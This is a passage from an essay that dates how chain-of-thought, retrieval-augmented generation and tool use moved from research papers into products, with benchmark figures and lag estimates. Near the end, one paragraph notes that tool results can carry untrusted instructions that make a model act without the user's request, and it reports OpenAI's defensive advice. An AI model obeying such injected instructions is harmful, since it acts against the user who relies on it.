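| ChatGPT writes steps unasked | Nov 2022 to Apr 2023 | Default, arithmetic only | 10 to 14 | – |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | First product | 31 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | Developer feature | 36 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Default | 42 | 40 |

The prompting method never became a developer feature, because there was nothing for a provider to switch on.

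### Whether o1 is the 2022 idea or a new one

Most people would give the adoption lag for chain-of-thought as 31 months, the time from the preprint to o1-preview. That is correct only if o1 uses the method that Wei and colleagues proposed.

Schiestle and Imbrie treat o1 as the prompting method built into the model. o1 also fits the original paper's definition of chain of thought, since it writes intermediate steps in natural language before it answers. Zelikman and colleagues' training work drew directly on the earlier prompting work. For common-sense questions, they started from the ten questions in Wei and colleagues' prompt and edited the steps only slightly.

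The main objection is that Wei and colleagues did not train a model. They showed that a large model could already reason in steps when prompted correctly, and by 2023 ChatGPT was doing so without the prompt. But o1 brought a larger improvement than we should expect if the idea were only to draw out this existing ability.

Training models to use chain-of-thought seems to have improved their capabilities considerably. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, o1-mini, a smaller model released on the same day as o1-preview, scored 136.6. The best earlier model in the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130.0. Epoch AI also found that after these first reasoning models came out, the highest score on the index rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without such training.

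The comparison of yearly rates is weaker than it looks because the two trends mostly cover different years, so better data or more computing power could account for some of the difference. The non-reasoning models' rise of 6 points a year was also uneven. Their top score hardly moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then climbed 11 points in a year to reach 137.6 with GPT-4.5. The speed-up with reasoning models is fairly modest compared with that last year. The jump in September 2024 is better evidence that the new training added something, although Epoch AI's margin of error for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0.

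*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives a reason why the training might be a separate idea. It starts from STaR and argues for going beyond the worked solution to "Meta-CoT", its term for the reasoning that leads to a solution. A textbook proof leaves out the false starts, and so did the eight examples in the original prompt. A model that learns from rewards can learn to backtrack from a failed approach without seeing an example in its prompt.

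Either view is defensible, but each has to define the idea the same way when dating its start and its deployment. If the idea is that a model should write steps before its answer, it starts in 2017 with Ling and colleagues, and o1 is a late use of it, with a lag of more than seven years. If the idea is to reward a model for correct answers reached through written steps, STaR is the better start and the lag to o1 is 29 months. If the idea is to prompt an existing model to write steps, the lag was over by April 2023, at least for arithmetic.

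The 31-month figure measures the time from the naming of a prompting trick until a company sold a model with large-scale training built around that trick. Because it spans two ideas, the prompting and the training, averaging it with the lags of single ideas would be a mistake. The 29 months from STaR look like the better estimate for the trained behaviour, and 10 to 14 months for the prompted one.

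### How many people use it

Common use requires at least half of a stated population. A few days after GPT-5 came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of ChatGPT's free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

Before August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT began and 11 months after o1-preview, fewer than 1% of free users used trained reasoning on a typical day. Putting it behind a router raised that share at least sevenfold within days, which suggests that having to select it from a menu had been a bigger obstacle than lack of interest. Daily use remained well below half in both groups, though some of the remaining users may have asked nothing that day that called for reasoning.

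Developers adopted reasoning models more quickly. *State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of the tokens at the start of 2025 and more than half by late in the year. By that measure, trained reasoning reached common use a little over three and a half years after STaR.

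But if the average request to a reasoning model uses six times as many tokens as other requests, one request in seven is enough to account for half of the tokens. People also tend to use reasoning models for long jobs such as programming, so these models' share of requests was probably lower than their share of tokens. And OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service for switching between models, so they are likely to try new ones early. The two sets of figures are compatible because they describe populations with different habits, and neither covers everybody who uses AI.

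### Whether asking for steps still helps

If models now reason without being asked, prompting them to do so should make little difference. By 2024 the benefits of the prompt already looked narrower than the early papers had suggested. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, and found that writing out steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Some of the models might have memorised answers to the test questions during training, which would inflate their scores for direct answers. The paper gives several reasons to trust the general result despite this, including that it also tested small models, which can memorise less.

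In 2025 Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the prompt on newer models in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They asked each model difficult science questions 25 times, because a model's answer to the same question can vary. Asking for steps modestly improved the results of models without built-in reasoning on average, but it also made them miss some questions they otherwise answered correctly. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer to answer.

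*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that a chain-of-thought prompt can even interfere with a model's reasoning. Developers now train models on so many step-by-step solutions that the models write out steps without being asked, and telling them how to do so may disrupt a style of reasoning that already works. The paper also notes that researchers still routinely use chain-of-thought prompts when they evaluate new models.

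Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that written steps still matter. Tests of the prompt compare it with a direct answer, which researchers usually get simply by asking for one. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning first, and many models do. Telling a model not to write out its reasoning didn't reliably stop this, since about a third of the answers from 29 open-weight models were still long.

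Ariel and colleagues therefore compared direct answers they had only requested with answers they had forced by giving the model no chance to reason in writing. The most accurate of their 36 models was a commercial one with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought improved its score by 2.7 points over the requested answers and 16.0 points over the forced ones, so the requested answers were already 13.3 points better than truly direct ones. In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline also changed which model gained more from chain-of-thought.

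If models have successfully adopted chain-of-thought, prompting for it should bring only a small gain, because the baseline already includes the method. The Wharton results fit this explanation, at least for the reasoning models, which write out their steps regardless of the prompt. By November 2026, according to Ariel and colleagues, users could no longer turn off reasoning in the flagship models.

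## Retrieval-augmented generation: from a trained architecture to search in products

Retrieval-augmented generation began as a trained architecture and mostly became a way of prompting, the reverse of chain-of-thought's move from prompting to training. Lewis and colleagues posted their paper on May 22, 2020. The idea reached developers within about ten months if products that leave out the paper's joint training count as using it. Otherwise, it may not have reached a product yet.

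### Search and reading before 2020

Researchers had long combined document search with question answering. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) name Microsoft's AskMSR, from 2002, as one of several predecessors of their system, DrQA.

DrQA's retriever compared the words and word pairs in a question with those in about 5 million Wikipedia articles, gave rare words more weight, and picked five articles. A neural network called the reader then selected the stretch of up to 16 tokens most likely to be the answer, so DrQA could only copy answers from the articles. In one test, the five articles contained the answer to 77.8% of the questions, compared with 62.7% for the top five from Wikipedia's own search engine.

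DrQA's retriever used a fixed formula, so it couldn't learn which articles were useful. Two papers in early 2020 made the search trainable.

In February, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a retriever while the language model was still learning to fill in missing words. Suppose the text is "the ___ at the top of the pyramid". A passage that mentions the pyramidion, the capstone of a pyramid, makes the missing word easier to guess, so training should raise that passage's score. For a text *x*, a missing word *y* and a passage *z*, training pushes the score up or down by

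*r*(*z*) = [ *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*) − 1 ] · *p*(*z* | *x*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the model's average chance of guessing the word over all the passages the retriever might pick. If that average is 0.2 and the pyramidion passage raises the chance to 0.5, the bracket equals 1.5 and the passage's score goes up. If a passage lowers the chance to 0.1, the bracket equals −0.5 and its score goes down. Nobody has to label which passages are relevant. But every change to the network that encoded the passages made the stored index out of date, so a second program had to re-encode all the documents every several hundred training steps.

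*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, April 2020) presented a way to train a retriever with less computation. The researchers used pairs of questions and relevant passages from existing datasets to train two networks, one to encode questions and one to encode passages, each as a list of 768 numbers. Training raised the inner product of the two lists for correct pairs and lowered it for wrong ones. The wrong pairs took little extra computation because, in a batch of 128 questions, each question could be paired with the correct passages for the other 127.

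On questions from real Google searches, the top 20 passages retrieved by Karpukhin and colleagues' method contained the answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25, a standard keyword formula. A thousand training pairs were enough for the method to beat BM25. They give the example of someone asking for the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the passage says "villain", which a keyword search would probably miss. The method did worse than BM25 on one dataset, SQuAD, by 63.2% to 68.8%. They suspected this was partly because the people who wrote those questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words.

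### What Lewis and colleagues built

Lewis and colleagues, a group that included three of the dense retrieval paper's authors, connected that retriever to BART, a text-writing model with 400 million parameters. Their system worked like this:

1. Before any question arrives, the document encoder turns 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each into lists of numbers and stores them in an index.
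2. The question encoder does the same for the question, and the index returns the closest passages (five or ten during training).
3. BART reads the question with one passage at a time and gives each possible answer a probability.
4. The program adds up these probabilities, giving more weight to the passages that the retriever scored higher.

In symbols, with *x* for the question, *y* for the answer and *z* for a passage, the last step is

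*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. If three passages have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and BART gives the answer "1972" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 when reading them, the total is 0.48 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.56. A second version of the system did this sum for each token instead of for the whole answer, so one sentence could draw on several passages. Given the word "Hemingway", it relied on one passage to begin the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another to begin *The Sun Also Rises*.

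The training data contained questions and answers but didn't mark the right passage for each question, although the retriever had already learned from such labels in earlier training. In the original paper, training adjusted the generator, BART, together with the retriever's question encoder. The document encoder and the index stayed fixed, which avoided the repeated re-encoding of documents that REALM needed.

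Scores on three sets of questions show the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer:

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (11 billion parameters), no documents | 34.5 | 37.4 | – |
| T5 with extra training on names and dates | 36.6 | 44.7 | – |
| REALM | 40.4 | 40.7 | 46.8 |
| Dense retrieval with a reader that copies | 41.5 | 41.1 | 50.6 |
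| RAG, same passage for the whole answer | 44.5 | 45.2 | 52.2 |

RAG beat T5, a model with more than 25 times as many parameters as RAG's generator, though on WebQuestions it led the better version of T5 by only half a point. On a fourth dataset, TriviaQA, RAG scored slightly lower than the system that copies answers from retrieved passages (56.8 against 57.9). Because RAG generates its answers, it also got 11.8% right on the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, while a system that only copies would get none of them right.

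Lewis and colleagues also measured how much the joint training helped. Accuracy on the development questions for Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 41.2% when they froze the retriever, and to 31.8% when they replaced it with BM25 keyword search. The quality of the search evidently mattered more than training the retriever and generator together. The generator in the frozen version had still been trained to use retrieved passages, so the test didn't measure how well an untrained generator would have done.

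Reviewers for the NeurIPS conference called the work by Lewis and colleagues "neat although not strikingly novel" and pointed out that others had explored the idea in various ways. They rightly accepted it for its strong results and its "potential impact on practice".

### What products used instead

Meta AI's *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2020) announced an open-source release of the trained system on September 28, four months after the preprint. Meta AI's *Blender Bot 2.0* (July 2021) presented a chatbot built on the same architecture. An extra network wrote internet search queries, and the chatbot read the results before replying. Human evaluators found that it made up facts in 3.0% of cases, down from 9.1% for the previous version. But Facebook released it through a research platform for other researchers to build on, so it does not count as the first product.

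By then OpenAI was already selling a simpler version. *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, March 25, 2021) describes the recently launched Answers endpoint, which searched documents the developer supplied, added the relevant text to the prompt, and had GPT-3 complete it. OpenAI suggested using it for customer support bots "with no fine-tuning". Lewis and colleagues had trained BART to use retrieved passages, but GPT-3 followed prompts well enough that developers could skip that step.

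Developers could also build the whole system themselves. In January 2023, the programmer Simon Willison's *How to implement Q&A against your documentation with GPT3, embeddings and Datasette* showed how to put text from a website into a GPT-3 prompt. The embeddings in the title are lists of numbers that each encode a passage. Willison also asked about the grey box on a utility pole, which he had never written about. GPT-3 answered entirely from what it had learned in training, which showed that a model doesn't have to use the text pasted into its prompt.

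The first version to get wide attention was a chat mode for Microsoft's search engine Bing, which launched on February 7, 2023, in a limited preview with a waiting list (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* explains that a component called the Orchestrator generated search queries and passed the results to an OpenAI model, a process the company called grounding. Microsoft described the model as "customized specifically for search".

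OpenAI gave ChatGPT its own search engine on October 31, 2024. Analytics Drift's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Search* reports that it used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had fine-tuned for search, partly on outputs from o1-preview. The largest products thus fall between the 2020 architecture and simply pasting retrieved text into a prompt. Their makers adapted the model to work with a search engine, but neither company described training the two together.

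### The lag under each reading

On the broad reading, where RAG means adding retrieved text to the input of a model that writes the answer, the end points are these:

| Event | Date | End point | Months after Lewis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Answers endpoint | Mar 2021 | Developer feature | 10 |
| Perplexity opens to the public | Dec 2022 | First product | 30 |
| Bing chat preview | Feb 2023 | Default, invited users only | 32 |
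| ChatGPT search for all logged-in users | Dec 2024 | Default | 54 |

The developer feature came well before the first known product, but it doesn't fully meet the test for deployment. OpenAI reviewed every application before a developer could release it, so paying customers could try the feature without knowing whether they would be allowed to use it in public. Somebody quite likely sold a support bot built on the feature in 2021, which would make the true lag to a first product much shorter than 30 months. OpenAI already counted more than 300 applications using GPT-3, but few of their makers explained how they worked.

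Perplexity, a start-up whose site answers questions from web search results, is the first clear case of a retrieval product that anyone could use. Bing's preview came two months later and doesn't count as a first product because people had to wait for an invitation. It is still relevant to when retrieval became the default because, according to a document that Microsoft (2023) published in April, Bing used web results whenever people were looking for information, without their having to ask.

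For ChatGPT, the date depends on the account. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) says all logged-in users got the feature on December 16, 2024, so a new free account had it by then at the latest. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds large language model-powered search engine to ChatGPT* (2024) reported that search would start automatically for "some queries". It is uncertain whether those included most of the queries where search would have helped, so 54 months may slightly understate the lag.

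If adoption is read narrowly to require joint training, none of the products in the table is a documented case. RAG as published would then be a censored case, with a lag of more than 78 months as of December 2026, unless some company has used joint training without announcing it.

Joint training added less than three points on Natural Questions. This small gain is another reason to prefer the broad reading, but that reading needs an earlier start date. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that earlier chatbots used keyword search to find text and fed it directly to a model that wrote replies. They cite *Wizard of Wikipedia*, which appeared in 2019, and starting there adds at least a year to every figure in the table. If systems that copy an answer from retrieved text count too, starting with DrQA adds just over three years. The 30-month figure is too short because it mixes the two readings.

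Most of the wait for the new Bing seems to have been for a better language model, since Microsoft already had a search engine. Microsoft says that OpenAI shared its next model in the summer of 2022, and that seeing it inspired the Bing team to explore combining it with search. The preview opened roughly half a year later. A forecaster who looked only at the retrieval research in 2020 would have missed that the date depended on a model good enough to make people want to talk to a search engine.

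### Use in organisations

Evidence on common use is much weaker. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 practitioners about how their companies used RAG. They describe the research field as well established but write that industry adoption "is now beginning". They wrote this in August 2025, more than five years after the preprint and eight months after search became available to every ChatGPT user with an account.

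These statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of use. An employee who asks ChatGPT about today's news benefits from retrieval even if nobody at the company has built anything. A company that wants answers from its own contracts has to collect the documents, decide who may see them, and check whether the answers are right. Thirteen interviews are enough to describe that work, but not to estimate what share of companies have done it. There is therefore no reliable date for when RAG came into common use in organisations. The lag could be as short as a few years, or it may not have ended yet.

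### Long prompts, repeated searches and grep

Since then, three developments have raised the question of whether retrieval is becoming obsolete. One is larger context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. If a whole employee handbook fits into the prompt, the system doesn't need to search for the right page.

Putting every document in the model's context window works for a handbook but not for large collections. The Wikipedia collection that Karpukhin and colleagues used contains 21 million passages of 100 words, or about 2.1 billion words. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 English words, so the collection is about 2,800 times too large. Even when everything fits, the model has to process all of it to answer a question about one paragraph, which takes time and money.

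Longer context windows can also make retrieval more useful, because the model can read more search results and the search doesn't have to rank the right passage first. Shortly after the Bing preview began, Microsoft planned to send the model four times as much text from search results to make its answers more accurate.

Models now also decide for themselves when and what to search. The Bing Orchestrator was already generating queries one after another in 2023, and ChatGPT chooses whether to search. This changes what a good retriever has to do. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a retriever trained specifically for models that search repeatedly. It reports that this retriever was about 3.2 points more accurate on average than the next best one when paired with the project's own search agent, and about 2 points better with two other agents. Retrievers designed for ordinary RAG did not consistently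 beat general-purpose ones in this setting.

The developers trained both the agent and the retriever over two rounds. This is much closer to what Lewis and colleagues had in mind than pasting retrieved text into a prompt. Research on trained retrieval had continued the whole time. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) traces it through two systems from 2022, RETRO and Atlas. RETRO showed that a model with a large external collection of text could match larger models that had none. The narrow version of RAG could still reach products this way, long after the broad version did.

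Coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision, pose the strongest challenge to the vector index, the stored lists of numbers that dense retrieval depends on. They can search files directly with grep, a decades-old program that finds every line containing a given text. Grep needs no index, so changes to a file are searchable immediately.

Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with vector retrieval on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a test that uses long conversation histories. They ran the questions through their own agent software and through Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Grep generally gave more accurate answers, but scores also depended strongly on the agent software and on whether it put search results straight into the prompt or into a file for the model to open. Because the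 study used only 116 questions, all of one type, it is decent evidence that grep can be more accurate but doesn't reliably show how often it is.

*GrepSeek* (2026) found a similar result on a broader set of tests. It trained a model to search a text collection directly, in the style of grep, and compared it with agents that used conventional retrievers. The trained model had the best overall score, significantly ahead of the best system with dense retrieval, and came first on five of eight benchmarks. Its advantage was largest on questions that need several facts from different places. It also beat ordinary single-search RAG.

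In 2020, dense retrieval beat keyword search by a wide margin on most question sets. A plausible explanation for the reversal since then is that the earlier systems searched only once per question. If a search for "bad guy" finds nothing, a current model can search again for "villain", handling some of the differences in wording that trained encoders used to handle.

Retrieval has not been replaced, since grep also fetches text that the model then reads. On a broad definition, a coding agent that searches a folder is still using RAG. But doing a single vector search before the model starts writing is losing ground, at least in the tests reported in *GrepSeek* and by Sen and colleagues. Retrieval has become one of the steps a model takes while working on a task.

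### When an adoption ends

The time an idea takes to reach deployment does not show how long the deployed system stays in use. OpenAI's Answers endpoint lasted about 20 months. In *Answers, Classification, Search Endpoint Deprecation*, OpenAI told developers that newer methods gave better results and that access would end on December 3, 2022. It recommended search with embeddings, where the developer's own software finds the text and puts it into the prompt.

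By a strict count, the developer feature that had arrived after ten months was gone, but developers were still adopting the idea. Willison's guide to building it by hand came out the following month. A record of adoption should therefore give start and end dates for each end point and note what came next. Otherwise, the removal of one feature can look like the failure of the method, or a method can still be counted as a default years after leading systems have stopped using it.

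Bing was already running repeated searches in its first preview, so RAG with a single search may never have been the default in a leading system, even though many developers learned RAG that way.

Names are an even worse guide to when adoption ends. The internet company Cloudflare renamed its AutoRAG service AI Search, and *Migrate from AutoRAG Search API* describes how developers can move their programs to the new name. A count of products with "RAG" in the name would drop by one, although the service is still running.

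## Tool use: from ReAct to agents in products

Models can call many tools, including search engines, calculators, calendars and programs that run code. OpenAI gave some ChatGPT users access to a set of these tools in March 2023, less than six months after Yao and colleagues posted the ReAct preprint in October 2022. No product or developer feature based on chain-of-thought or retrieval arrived that soon after its paper. But OpenAI had been working on tool use for well over a year by then, and its announcement doesn't mention ReAct.

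The six-month figure conflates three ideas that started at different times. By 2021, researchers had shown that a model could call a tool by writing a command for the scaffold to run. ReAct added written reasoning between calls. A paper from February 2023 described how to train a model to judge when a call is useful.

### Calling a tool

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could write commands to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, or save a quotation. After each command, it received a summary of the question, the current page and what it had done so far. Once it had collected enough quotations, it wrote an answer with references.

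GPT-3 hadn't been trained to use these commands, so people recorded about 6,000 examples of themselves answering questions with the browser. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and most of these comparisons were used to train a second model to score answers. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest score. Judges preferred its answers 56% of the time over those written by the people who had recorded the examples, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit.

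December 2021 is a reasonable start date for tool calling, but there are earlier candidates. Facebook's Blender Bot 2.0 wrote its own search queries in July 2021, and a 2019 paper gave the language model BERT a calculator.

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, May 2022) described a design that connects several tools. A small neural network called a router reads each request and sends it to a calculator, a currency converter, a database or a general language model. The hard part is turning a sentence into the right input for the tool. The paper's model, trained only on single-digit sums, passed nine-digit sums to the calculator without a mistake, while GPT-3 alone got 25.5% of four-digit sums right. But a model trained on numerals scored only 15.6% when the numbers in the same kinds of problems were written as words.

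Karpas and colleagues worked at AI21 Labs, which was already piloting the system with a few partners when they published. Commercial work on tool calling was therefore under way five months before ReAct, although a pilot with selected partners isn't a first product.

Three weeks later, *TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022) showed that a model could learn to call tools from far fewer examples. The method is close to the STaR loop, with tool calls in place of written steps. Starting from 150 demonstrations, a 220-million-parameter model with a search tool beat a 3-billion-parameter model without one on questions from real Google searches. Searching was easier than it would be in practice, because the index held only passages that people had already marked as containing answers.

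### What written reasoning added

WebGPT needed thousands of human demonstrations. For ReAct, Yao and colleagues put between one and six worked examples in the prompt of the largest PaLM model and did no training. They tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, where the model has to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

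| Prompting method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Tool calls without written thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, falling back on 21 chains of thought if it finds no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| 21 chains of thought, falling back on ReAct if they disagree | 34.2 | 64.6 |

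On HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than both chain-of-thought alone and a prompt with no reasoning or tools. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers each from ReAct and chain-of-thought. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's, and a common one was repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. The search tool mostly fetched pages by their exact names, so these results probably understate what ReAct could do with a good search engine.

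The gains were larger on tasks that consist mainly of actions. ALFWorld is a text game about household jobs, such as finding a piece of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of 134 games. The best prompt without written thoughts completed 45%, and BUTLER, a system trained on 100,000 expert games for each type of job, completed 37%. On WebShop, a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement 40.0% of the time. The rate was 30.1% without thoughts, about 29% for systems trained on the task, and 59.6% for human experts.

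*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the ALFWorld result. It attributes the model's success to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the test problem, and finds that alternating thoughts with actions makes no difference. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, hurt performance. These findings don't undermine the FEVER result, where the model had to look up facts, but they are a serious problem for anyone building a product, because users bring tasks that nobody wrote a matching example for.

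Yao and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning was a likely remedy. When prompted, smaller versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct than with any of the three simpler methods. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model using ReAct beat the 62-billion-parameter model with any prompting method. As with chain-of-thought, training helped models that were too small to learn the behaviour from a prompt.

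### Learning when to call

To learn to use tools, WebGPT and TALM needed questions with known answers or people to demonstrate how to find the answers, and could not learn from ordinary text. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead had a model add tool calls to its own training text.

Their example sentence is "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." From a few human-written demonstrations, the model proposes places where a tool might help. Here it inserts a call to a calculator just before "29%", and a program runs it:

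Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29

The model then reads the text with and without the call and its result. Training keeps the call only if the result makes the words that follow easier to predict. The measure is the loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next tokens a low probability. For a text *x*, a call at position *i*, and some extra text *z* placed in front,

*L*(*z*) = − Σ *w*ⱼ₋ᵢ · log *p*(*x*ⱼ | *z*, *x*₁ … *x*ⱼ₋₁)

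where the sum runs over the tokens from position *i* onwards. The weights *w* are one third for the next token and shrink to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help with the text right after it. The filter keeps the call if

min[ *L*(no call), *L*(call without result) ] − *L*(call with result) ≥ *τ*

Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.1 without the calculator's result and 0.8 with it, and nothing else changes. The unweighted loss on that token falls by log(0.8 / 0.1) = 2.08. The token has a weight of one third, so the weighted loss falls by 0.69. The call passes if the threshold *τ* is 0.5 and fails if it is 1. The filter also compares the loss with that of the call without its result, so it doesn't keep calls whose wording alone gives the answer away. Calls for facts the model already knows also fail, because the loss is already low without them.

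Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text that kept the remaining tool calls. On three sets of statements, each missing a fact, the fine-tuned model scored 5.2 to 18.6 points higher than the best version without tools, and it also beat the much larger GPT-3. In 98.1% of cases it queried a tool that was itself a language model with retrieval, which means much of the gain came from that tool.

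Toolformer allowed only one tool call per text, to prevent the model from calling tools endlessly. The model therefore couldn't use one result to decide on the next search, as ReAct does. Toolformer's filter kept calls whose results made nearby text easier to predict, which works for a calculator but not for actions such as sending an email, because they rarely make any text easier to predict.

### Dates for the end points

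The first code to use ReAct appeared in the same month as the preprint. On October 26, 2022, Harrison Chase (2022) added a "react chain" to LangChain, a two-day-old open-source package for building software on language models, and linked to the paper in the note describing the change. In November, Chase added an example that used the "search", "lookup" and "finish" actions of Yao and colleagues. LangChain let developers run the ReAct loop on OpenAI's models, but a third party made it, so it doesn't count as a developer feature.

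OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced tools from companies including Expedia and Instacart, along with OpenAI's own web browser and code interpreter. OpenAI initially gave access to a small group from a waiting list, so the release doesn't meet the test for a first product either.

OpenAI announced function calling as a supported API feature on June 13, 2023, in *Function calling and other API updates*. A developer describes the available functions, and the model returns a structured request when one of them would help. The developer's code then runs the function, as in ReAct. OpenAI had fine-tuned the models to recognise when a call was needed.

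On the day of the release, Willison called function calling "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". It did use the same loop as ReAct, but the models could call a function without first writing any reasoning, and the written reasoning was ReAct's main contribution.

Anthropic's *Claude can now use tools* comes closer. It announced general access to tool use and said that Claude 3 Opus would include its thinking in marked sections of its output. *Anthropic’s Claude 3 Opus and tool use are generally available* (Bardoliwalla, 2024) and *Anthropic makes its Claude 3 family more versatile through tool use* (The Decoder, 2024) both date the release to May 31, 2024. Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* told developers to include a code with an April date, so a public beta had probably opened that month. If so, counting betas would shorten this lag by almost two months.

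OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering, as with o1, and also to call tools such as web search and Python while reasoning.

| Event | Date | End point | Months after WebGPT | Months after ReAct | Months after Toolformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | Mar 2023 | First product, invited users only | 15 | 5 | 1 |
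| OpenAI function calling | Jun 2023 | Developer feature, calls only | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude 3 tool use | May 2024 | Developer feature, with written reasoning | 29 | 19 | 15 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Product with trained-in reasoning between calls | 40 | 30 | 26 |

The best estimate of the lag from preprint to developer feature is 18 months for tool calling alone, from WebGPT to function calling, and 19 months for ReAct's combination of reasoning and tool calls. The 30 months from ReAct to o3 measure a different lag, the time until a product used a model trained to carry out the whole loop.

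It is harder to say when reasoning between tool calls became the default, but it was probably in August 2025 or later, at least 34 months after ReAct. ChatGPT could search unprompted by December 2024, but new accounts didn't get a reasoning model without selecting one until GPT-5 in August 2025.

In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting tools to AI applications. A shared format reduces the number of connectors needed for five applications and 20 tools from as many as 100 to 25, one for each application and each tool. OpenAI had predicted in its plugins announcement that such open standards would emerge. The protocol made tools easier to connect but didn't change how a model chooses among them, and having more tools can make that choice harder. Anthropic now recommends adding a tool that searches the others when there are ten or more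 of them or the model keeps picking the wrong one.

### Why early agents were unreliable

An agent is a system in which a model works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and using the results to decide what to do next. By March 2023, agents were cheap to build. Willison (2023) pointed to developers running ReAct loops in LangChain, and to a tenfold price cut for OpenAI's chat model that made the many model calls these loops require affordable.

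That spring, the best-known example became AutoGPT, an open-source program that took a broad goal from the user and had a model plan the steps and carry them out with tools. Judging by news stories or downloads, autonomous agents had arrived about half a year after the ReAct preprint. But a year later, the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital said in *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents* that AutoGPT and a similar program, BabyAGI, had "captured our imaginations—and then things went quiet."

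A convincing demonstration may not lead to a useful product, because the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes 77% of five-step tasks, 60% of ten-step tasks and 8% of fifty-step tasks. To complete 90% of the fifty-step tasks, it would need to get 99.8% of steps right. The formula is too pessimistic for agents that are good at noticing and recovering from mistakes. The prompted models of 2022 often failed to recover. ReAct, for example, sometimes repeated its earlier thoughts and actions.

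In June 2023, Willison (2023) relayed a remark by Sam Altman that plugins had not yet found product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them. Willison used the browser and code interpreter every day but hadn't kept using any plugin from another company. It was often easier to click through a website than to explain to a chatbot what to do on it.

Letting a model read tool results also created a security risk. When OpenAI released function calling, it acknowledged that untrusted text from a tool could contain instructions for the model to do things the user never asked for. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user before sending an email or buying anything. The advice is sensible, but asking before every important action limits what an agent can do alone.

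Tests of tool use could miss failures like these if they assumed ideal conditions. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) points out that many approaches assume the user has given enough detail and the right tool is available. It tests models on requests where one of these is missing, such as a question about flights when the flight-checking tool is unavailable. The sensible response is to ask the user or report the problem, but training only on successful calls gives a model no examples of either.

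### How companies build agents

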